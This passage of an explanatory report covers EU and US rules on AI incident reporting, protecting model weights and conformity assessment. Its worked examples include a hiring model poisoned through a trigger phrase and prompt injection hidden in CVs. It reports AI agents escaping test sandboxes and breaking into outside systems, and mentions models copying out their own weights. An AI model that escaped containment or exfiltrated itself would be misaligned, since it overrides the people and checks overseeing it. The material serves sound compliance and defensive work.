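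The 24-hour reporting period begins when the manufacturer becomes aware. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, this happens when an initial assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform does not record that moment, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes, so manufacturers need their own records to prove that they reported on time.

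Article 73 still applies from August 2, 2026, the date on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, because the Digital Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter. But one of those sections contains the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk, which applies from December 2, 2027, under the current text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Until then, Article 73 has no high-risk hiring tools to cover. The exemption for systems already on sale seems to extend to reporting as well, so an old version whose design never changes significantly may never fall under Article 73.

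The screening company would report to national authorities because it uses someone else's model. Providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model generally report to the Commission's AI Office instead. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the separate deadlines for developers of the most capable models.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose both laws apply because the company sells the plug-in and released a redesigned tool in January 2028. The coaching firm's phrase is already in the model.

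| Time | What happens | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 7, 09:00 | A German employer complains that several weak candidates scored above 90 and all used the same odd phrase | None yet; the company notes the time |
| 11:00 | Engineers save exact copies of the live model, its settings and its logs | None |
| 15:00 | The phrase adds 30 points to weak CVs. Records link it to one coaching firm, which sells it online | The company records that it is now aware |
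| 17:00 | The company restores the last model trained before the phrase appeared | It warns the employers |
| Wednesday, March 8, 10:00 | A review finds that the undeserved interviews, in Germany, France and Spain, went mostly to men, and that better-qualified women missed out | The Article 73 deadlines probably start |
| 15:00 | 24 hours have passed | Cyber Resilience Act early warning due |
| Friday, March 10, 15:00 | 72 hours have passed | Cyber Resilience Act full notification due |
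| End of Friday, March 10 | Two days after the review | Article 73 report due if this is a widespread infringement |
| Tuesday, March 21 | 14 days after the rollback | Cyber Resilience Act final report due, if the company reported a vulnerability and the rollback counts as a fix |
| Thursday, March 23 | 15 days after the review | Article 73 report due if the infringement is not widespread |
| Monday, April 10 | One month after the full notification | Cyber Resilience Act final report due if the company reported a severe incident |

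An authority might argue that the 24-hour period for the early warning began with the customer's complaint. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a complaint can start the period, although the Commission's test allows time for an initial assessment. The company would avoid this argument by sending the early warning before 09:00 on Wednesday. If it misses the 24-hour deadline, it won't be fined, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts small companies from that penalty, but the exemption doesn't cover the later deadlines.

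It is less clear whether a poisoned model counts under the Cyber Resilience Act at all. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a learned preference for a meaningless phrase fits that definition. It is harder to say whether the vulnerability was "actively exploited". ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* explains that this requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. The firm's clients hardly had permission to manipulate the scores, even though the employers invited everyone to apply and the clients used the normal form.

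The case for calling it a severe incident is stronger, because that category includes incidents that damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions, and scoring is this product's main function. Both categories have the same first two deadlines, so the company can send the early warning before settling the category, but it should plan for the earlier of the two final report deadlines. Under the Act, the 14 days start when a "corrective or mitigating" measure is available. The rollback probably counts as such a measure, not just the retrained model that follows.

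Under the AI Act, the company first has to decide whether the system malfunctioned. The European Commission published draft guidance for consultation in September 2025, along with the reporting template on its *AI Act* page. Under the draft, misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour can count as malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A model that gives 30 points for a meaningless phrase seems to qualify. The Commission appears not to have published a final version, although the Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025.

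A malfunction is reportable only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper also reports that industry has widely criticized these terms as vague.

Wednesday's review matters more than Tuesday's discovery because it showed that women lost interviews disproportionately, which may be sex discrimination. If the people who lost interviews had nothing in common, the result would be unfair but might not breach anyone's fundamental rights, and Article 73 might not apply. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide, gives a hiring system that systematically discriminates by gender as an example of a serious incident. The company isn't exempt just because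 recruiters made the final decisions, since indirect causes count.

The two-day limit applies if the infringement is "widespread", which broadly means it harms people's collective interests in several member states. Because employers in three countries are affected, the company should assume the limit applies. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the company can send what it knows by Friday and add the rest later. The period can also start when a deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the company's contracts should require employers to report suspected incidents to it immediately.

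Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rolling back on Tuesday afternoon stops further harm, and the copies saved at 11:00 preserve the evidence, but a cautious company would phone the authority before rolling back. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. For the screening company, that means rescoring every affected application with the restored model and giving employers the names of the people who should have been invited.

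## Extra duties for developers of the most capable models

A developer can't undo the theft of its model's weights, whereas the screening company can go back to an older model the same afternoon it discovers a poisoned one. The thief can copy the files, run them on private computers, and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer's filters and monitoring don't help because they run on the developer's own servers.

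The theft of a CV screener is mostly a commercial loss. The theft of a model that can find flaws in software or help with weapons research also puts the public at risk. Lawmakers have therefore added duties for the developers of the most capable models, often called *frontier models*. The screening company has none of these duties. The weights of its base model are already in a public repository, so nobody can keep them secret.

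*Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why weights are an attractive target. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. RAND cites an estimate that someone who stole such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By 2024 at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly.

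### Stealing a model and imitating one

A thief who wants a model's weights needs access to them, perhaps by hacking the developer's network or bribing an employee. An imitator can instead train another model on the original's answers, as the screening company's competitor would. This is called *distillation*, and it may require only some ordinary paid accounts. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the imitator still has to pay for training. *Model extraction* tries to recover the weights themselves, or something close to them.

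Most of the new rules are about break-ins. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers unauthorised access to models and model theft, and California's law covers the unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights. Much less of the regulation deals with copying a model through its answers. The EU code suggests limiting a model's output rate, and the defence act requires the Pentagon to address model extraction in its policy. Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers confidentiality attacks, but only on high-risk systems. Otherwise, developers rely mainly on their terms of service and trade secret law.

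A limit on how fast data can leave is more useful against theft than against imitation. If the weights take up *S* bytes and a connection carries *r* bytes per second, copying them takes at least

*t* = *S* / *r*

seconds. Suppose that the weights take up two terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a thief needs 33 minutes. At ten kilobytes per second, the same theft takes more than six years. But a million answers of 500 words each come to only about three gigabytes, which could leave through the slower connection in three and a half days. To stop an imitator, the developer has to look for patterns in the questions, as the screening company does.

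The limit is also hard to set for a popular service. A model that generates a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, legitimately sends out four megabytes per second. A thief who could use all that capacity would have the weights in under six days, so the developer needs separate limits for separate connections. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them very useful and cheap, and others thought they would obstruct customers without stopping thieves.

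### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each is meant to withstand. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multi-factor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
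| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted program, with approval from more than one person; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

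To build the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They put each defence at the lowest level where it would be needed. Eight of the methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may not have considered them.

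Strong security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a developer guards its main data centre well but an engineer keeps a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief will take that copy. For this reason, SL2 already requires developers to track every copy of the weights on their networks.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, but others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. A few thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are best read as informed judgements, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

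RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The researchers who wrote the report have since proposed a national effort to reach SL5, in an essay published by IFP, an American think tank. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the goal into control specifications, developed with frontier laboratories and government partners. Like NIST's overlays, it builds on Special Publication 800-53, but some of its requirements differ greatly from current practice.

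The levels deal only with theft, so a developer could reach SL5 and still release a poisoned model. They also don't cover the methods that make a model good, for which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a parallel set of five levels. These methods are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### The EU's code of practice

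Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. "Adequate" is as vague as "appropriate" in Article 15, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes the requirement more specific. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Other providers have to demonstrate compliance another way.

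Under Commitment 6, a signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and the signatory must take into account what its models can do now and are likely to do later. It then applies the measures in Appendix 4, which has five parts:

- General security (4.1) includes multi-factor login, email filtering and regular software updates.
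- Protection of unreleased weights (4.2) includes a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encryption, and restricted entry to data centres.
- Interfaces to the weights (4.3) need explicit permission for each person and program, which the signatory checks at least every six months. This part also contains the limits on output.
- Insider threats (4.4) call for background checks on staff, and for checks on training data for signs of tampering. The code counts a model that copies its own weights out as an insider threat, so this part also requires isolated environments around models.
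- Security assurance (4.5) includes red-teaming, outside reviews where the signatory lacks expertise, and a team that responds to alerts.

Each measure has an objective, and a signatory may replace the measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the replacement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This flexibility is sensible for companies with very different data centres, but the AI Office must then judge whether two different measures are equally good.

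Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. For other models it applies until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The code's third draft, from March 2025, set SL3 as a minimum. In the final text, each signatory chooses its own goal, and RAND's report appears only as an example of guidance that signatories might compare their measures with. The measures in Appendix 4 also don't match any single level. They range from multi-factor login, which belongs to SL1, to *confidential computing*, which belongs to SL4 and protects the weights in memory while a processor is using them. The code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". Two signatories could therefore both follow Commitment 6 even if one were much easier to steal from.

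### What the Commission can do

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

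Using these powers requires people with the technical skill to check, for example, whether a laboratory's network is really isolated. According to a headline from the news agency Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governments are struggling to provide the expertise and money that such oversight needs. The AI Office can call on ENISA and a panel of outside scientists, but both also have other work.

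### Executive Order 14409

The US government asks for cooperation instead. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models".

A model is covered if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that its cyber capabilities are advanced enough. The order leaves the threshold to a classified benchmarking process, so outsiders can't easily work out which models qualify. A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development.

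If the model is covered, the developer may give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may come much later. The government can also help choose the partners. While it has access, it must accept suitable conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk.

The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Developers can release a model without taking part, and those that do take part receive no official approval. The section sets no standard for how developers must protect weights on their own servers.

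The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short. Government systems that hold sensitive details about many models would also attract attackers. The order relies entirely on existing budgets.

According to the same report, the administration has been more forceful outside this framework, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers therefore cannot assume that the government will rely only on voluntary measures.

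### State laws and federal bills

The binding American duties come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main security duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

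SB 53 doesn't say how strong the protection must be. A developer that publishes a modest plan and keeps to it is in a better legal position than one that publishes an ambitious plan and falls short, which gives developers a reason to promise less. But because developers must publish their plans, customers and researchers can compare them.

The law requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of the weights, if it results in death or bodily injury. This leaves a gap, because a foreign intelligence service might secretly copy a model and hurt nobody for years, and the theft alone wouldn't meet that condition.

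New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a similar framework and report incidents sooner than California requires.

Congress has not passed a comparable law for private developers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would outline security testing of frontier models and frameworks for transparency and assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, though its title suggests that it mainly addresses discrimination. Developers that sell to the Pentagon may face stricter duties first, under section 1513 of the defence act.

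| Rule | Which developers | Security duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | Binding on new models since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU code, Commitment 6 | Signatories | A Security Goal, and Appendix 4 or equivalent measures | Voluntary |
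| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities | None; offers government access before release | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights | Binding since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | Binding from January 1, 2027 |

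### What developers say they meet

Some companies had published security plans before the law required it, and these give an idea of how they compare with RAND's levels.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated its "ASL-3" security standard for a new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level in the company's own scheme and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on data leaving the systems that hold them. ASL-3 is meant to stop much the same attackers as SL3, mainly criminal groups and other capable attackers without state backing. However, it excludes sophisticated insiders, whereas SL3 is meant to withstand insiders generally. Anthropic also did not claim that ASL-3 would withstand the state attackers covered by SL4 and SL5.

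Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which level Google's data centres meet today.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of security controls for highly capable models, such as access management and audits, but doesn't set a RAND security level as a target. Readers can't easily tell from the list which attackers the controls would stop together.

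Outsiders therefore have to guess. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate of where things stood, because the information wasn't public. The speaker also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. That would breach SL2 regardless of the company's other controls. Developers have sound reasons not to publish the details of their defences, but they could say which attackers they are prepared for without helping those attackers much.

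### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 the danger also came from the developers' own models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that during tests that summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of other organisations, including the model repository Hugging Face. Nobody had stolen any weights, so most of the controls above would have been irrelevant. The relevant ones isolate a model during tests.

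By the end of August, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that account to Euronews and adds that the requests partly concerned whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On October 9, the European Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the Commission's page about the panel.

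The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives developers voluntary guidance on preparing for, handling and reporting such incidents.

The Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. It would then have to decide whether the AI Act covers these tests. Huxiu's article sets out the case that it doesn't. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. On this reading, a laboratory that tests an unreleased model would have no duties under Article 55 for that model.

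Andrš (2026) takes the opposing view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that a model kept in-house can still fall under the law. Recital 97 of the Act gives this view some support. Under that recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that breaks into another organisation's systems may well affect the rights of people whose data is there. But a recital only helps to interpret the law and can't create a duty by itself.

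A second argument concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". The agents acted on real systems, but the developers had meant the tests to stay inside a closed environment, and the Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. The exemption probably holds if the developer's intent decides the matter, and probably doesn't if the outcome does. The wording fits the first reading better, although under that reading a company benefits from failing to notice that agents could get out of its test environment.

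The exemption covers only work done before release, so it would be much weaker for a model already on sale. Whether an incident must be reported could therefore depend on its facts. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require reports of similar incidents in future.

Signatories of the EU code have also promised to manage risks and protect their models throughout development, including before release. The AI Office can cite that promise when it asks how a company isolates its tests. It would have more trouble basing a fine on the promise, because the code is a way to show compliance with the Act and can't extend the Act to models outside its scope.

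California's SB 53 addresses unreleased models more directly. It requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so they can't leave a model out of their plans just because no customer has access to it.

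## Proving that the requirements are met

From December 2, 2027, the screening company can't put a new hiring tool on the EU market until it has completed a *conformity assessment*, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Customers may ask for proof long before then. The company could assess the tool itself, pay an outside body to assess it, obtain a certificate for its management system, or let a customer audit it. Only self-assessment satisfies the Act for a hiring tool, but the company may use several of these routes.

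### Self-assessment

For most uses on the Annex III list, including recruitment, Article 43 of the Act requires a self-assessment called internal control. The provider first checks that its quality management system, meaning the policies and procedures that keep its products compliant, meets Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Finally, it checks that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

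If the tool meets the requirements, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers it in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to see the file before the first sale, but the company must keep it for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

Internal control covers all the requirements but does not require an independent check. In a company of twelve, the engineer who approves the prompt injection test may also have written the filter being tested. The company can bring in an outside auditor and still use the internal control route. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft of the EU standard for quality management, counts an audit as internal even when an external party conducts it on the company's behalf.

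Completing a good checklist is not enough to prove compliance with the Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) works through an assessment of a facial emotion recognition system, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The paper acknowledges that this structured exercise is not the procedure the Act requires.

### Assessment by an outside body

A *notified body* is an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to assess products. Providers of biometric systems must use one unless they have applied cited harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. If a medical device already needs a notified body under device law, the body will check it against the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure.

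For a biometric system, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and returns for periodic audits. It can ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the model only after other ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. An outside assessment can therefore include an attack on the model, but much of it is a review of documents the provider wrote. Attackers will also find new methods while the certificate is valid, which can be up to four years.

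The screening company could hire a testing laboratory voluntarily. The laboratory's report would strengthen the company's file, but the company would still have to sign the declaration and take responsibility for it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. It covers the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. A company can pay a certification body to audit it against the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

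At the screening company, the auditor would ask whether a process for assessing risks exists, who owns it, whether staff follow it and whether management reviews the results. Suppose the process requires a prompt injection test before every release, and the testers succeed in 40 of 100 attempts. Management records the result, accepts the risk and releases the tool. A diligent auditor might question that decision, but the company has followed its process and could well keep its certificate, which is evidence that the process exists but not that the model resists attack.

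Conforming to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show compliance with the AI Act either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission requested a separate European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality management system the Act requires. In CEN-CENELEC's draft of that standard, "quality" means meeting the Act's requirements, including its protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves organisations more freedom to set their own objectives. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had already pointed out the mismatch in May 2024.

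A company that holds the certificate can still reuse much of the work, since the European draft has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has neither should start with the European standard if it sells high-risk systems in the EU.

### A customer's audit

A customer can examine whatever the contract allows. A bank might interview the security lead, read the report on the last incident, and use a test account to submit ten CVs with hidden instructions to the hiring tool. An hour of testing could show more about the tool's resistance to prompt injection than a management certificate would. DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' technology risks, requires banks to secure audit rights over services that support critical or important functions. Hiring software probably doesn't qualify, so the bank would have to negotiate those rights.

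A bank audits a supplier to protect itself. Its auditors would want to know whether job applications could leak, but they might not ask whether honest applicants lose interviews to people who cheat. Small employers can rarely afford an audit, and a supplier with 200 customers can't host 200 audits. Most customers therefore send a questionnaire or accept a certificate, which is how they come to treat a management certificate as evidence of something the auditor never tested.

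American customers have to rely heavily on these methods because no general US statute requires a private company to prove that its model is secure.

### How presumption of conformity works

A harmonised standard changes the burden of proof. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a standard has this legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. The Commission then reviews the published standard and decides whether to cite it.

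Following a cited standard shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities. Suppose a German authority questions the screening tool's security in 2028. If the company has followed a cited cybersecurity standard, the authority must show that the company applied the standard incorrectly or that the tool breaches the Act anyway. If no such standard exists, the company must use its own evidence to show that its measures are appropriate.

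Manufacturers who rely on cited standards are presumed to comply, but an authority can rebut that presumption, and it covers only the requirements listed in the standard's annex. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission described these manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant", which is too strong if it suggests that an authority cannot challenge their compliance.

The AI Act now has its first cited standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the final version in July, and according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on October 14. The screening company can use the standard to gain a presumption that its quality management meets Article 17, but not that its model resists data poisoning under Article 15.

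The company would combine at least three standards:

| Standard | What it contributes | Part of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Who does what, and which records they keep | Article 17 | Cited |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Which harms are possible, how serious they are and whether to accept them | Article 9 | Draft |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Which attacks could cause those harms, and how to resist them | Article 15(5) | Draft |

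*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the quality management standard the structural backbone of the set. It also notes that risk management under the Act must cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The company's risk assessment should therefore consider that a successful prompt injection may deprive another applicant of an interview, as well as produce a wrong number. To meet requirements other than security, the company will also need standards on data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

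### Before the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard

The company doesn't have to wait for the other standards. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft on quality management lists four kinds of source that a provider can use to meet each requirement, alone or in combination:

- harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal;
- common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself;
- other standards;
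- other technical specifications or solutions, including ones the provider developed.

A provider that uses either of the last two must record which requirements the cited standards and common specifications don't fully cover. It must then justify its own measures and supply objective evidence that it meets every requirement.

The screening company could therefore use the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 now and describe it in the file as a draft. It should explain any departures from the draft. When the final standard is published, an engineer can compare the two versions and update only the entries that the changes affect. If the company wrote only "compliant with prEN 18282", the file would be nearly useless until then, because it would contain none of the company's own evidence.

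### One entry in the evidence file

Clause 12 of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) divides the documentation into general requirements, circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, and instructions for use. The table uses these headings to document one threat to the screening tool, an instruction hidden in a CV. The results are invented, and the pass marks come from the company's test plan.

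| Field | Heading in clause 12 | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | None; Annex ZA matches the standard to the Act | Article 15(5), resilience against attempts to alter outputs; filed under evasion |
| Circumstances | 12.2 | Strangers write the CVs, and the tool returns only a score |
| Vulnerability | 12.3 | The model can mistake an applicant's text for the company's instructions |
| Threat | 12.4 | An applicant hides an instruction that lifts a mediocre CV above the interview threshold of 70 |
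| Control | 12.6 | Pass on only visible text; flag instructions; have a recruiter read any CV whose model score differs from the simple program's by more than 25 points |
| Test | 12.6 | 300 varied attempts, with no successes allowed; then two testers who know the filters work for three weeks, and must need at least ten working days to succeed |
| Result | 12.6 | October 2027, version 4.2: no successes in 300; first adaptive success on day 12, with an instruction split between the CV and the cover letter |
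| Remaining risk | 12.5 | The 300 attempts can't exclude a success rate of about 1%; a skilled attacker may need less than three weeks; a smaller false gain may escape the 25-point check |
| Information for employers | 12.7 | Read each CV before inviting the applicant, and report unexplained high scores |
| Person responsible | None | The security lead, who can stop a release |
| Event that triggers a new check | None; clause 11.2 covers triggers for tests | Any retraining; a change to the base model, hidden instructions or filters; a successful attack in use; a new function, such as sending emails |

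The tool passed, but the testers also found an attack that works. The company should block that attack, repeat the broad test on the corrected version and add the new result below the old one. It should keep the successful attack on file because it is the most useful thing the testers learned.

Each entry should also link to its evidence. For example, "No successes in 300" should link to the 300 CVs, the scores and a hash of the tested model. An auditor could then rerun twenty of the attempts and compare the hash with that of the live model. If the hashes differ, the evidence is for a model that the company no longer uses.

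Clause 12 has no separate heading for the person responsible, but the quality management draft requires the provider to assign a specific role to approve risk control measures. The provider may outsource the work but remains responsible for it.

Frequent retraining could also require the company to repeat its conformity assessment, because every substantial modification requires a new one. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The company should therefore include in that documentation its retraining schedule, the checks that every new model must pass, and the limits on how far scores may change. Retraining within those limits should then need new tests but not a new conformity assessment.

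### Turning articles into checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for companies to find missing evidence. It groups the Act's requirements for high-risk systems under eleven headings, splits each into smaller requirements, and matches those to checks drawn from standards, audit manuals and research papers.

They classify each check by type and target. The type is either a *control*, which looks at procedures and safeguards, or a *test*, which looks at how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product. A company can sort its evidence into the eight categories this creates. If the screening company's only evidence on poisoning were procedures for handling data, the empty test categories would show that nobody had tried to poison a copy of the model.

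The proposal covers attacks in less detail. Its table on robustness has seven checks, including stress testing, drift detection and handing control to a person when the system fails. Red teaming is the only check listed under robustness to attacks, and for it the assessor examines whether adversarial testing takes place. A company could pass that check even if its testers broke the tool in an hour. All seven checks on human oversight are controls, so an assessor would confirm that recruiters can override the score but would not measure how often they notice a wrong one. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reusable starting point, not a complete list, and an assessor who uses it should add a column for results.

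*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) presents a list of questions specifically for hiring tools, developed with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions follow Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its list of required technical documentation. They apply to a system that reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters.

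The provider of the hiring tool is responsible for compliance, but the developer of the language model inside it has part of the evidence. The exercise exposed this problem, which better paperwork can't solve. Punzi and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, in which the provider uses another company's model without further training. The screening company is somewhat better off, because it has the weights and can attack them directly. But it can't say what checks the developer made for poisoned training data unless the developer tells it. If the company is honest, it will record that question as unanswered in its file and give its own search for backdoors as partial compensation.

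The questions are meant to help developers think and gather evidence, but they don't settle whether an answer is good enough. The researchers leave evaluating the toolkit empirically to future work, so nobody knows whether companies that use it build safer tools.

### A study that scored the gaps in three frameworks

Companies sometimes offer a general AI framework as evidence of security. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tried to measure how strong this evidence is. It examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); and ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's expert group published in 2020.

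Five researchers read each document line by line, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They recorded 136 concerns and grouped them by four causes: weak data protection, unenforceable controls, missing instructions and ambiguous wording. The ICO toolkit, for example, suggests mapping how data flows through a system but doesn't require it.

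The researchers then rated each concern's probability from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic), and combined the two ratings:

risk score = probability × severity

A "likely" and "critical" concern scores 4 × 3 = 12. If another researcher rated it one step lower on each scale, as "occasional" and "moderate", it would score 3 × 2 = 6, half as much.

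For each framework, the study also calculated a "compliance-security gap":

gap = (concerns rated high or extremely high) / (all concerns) × 100%

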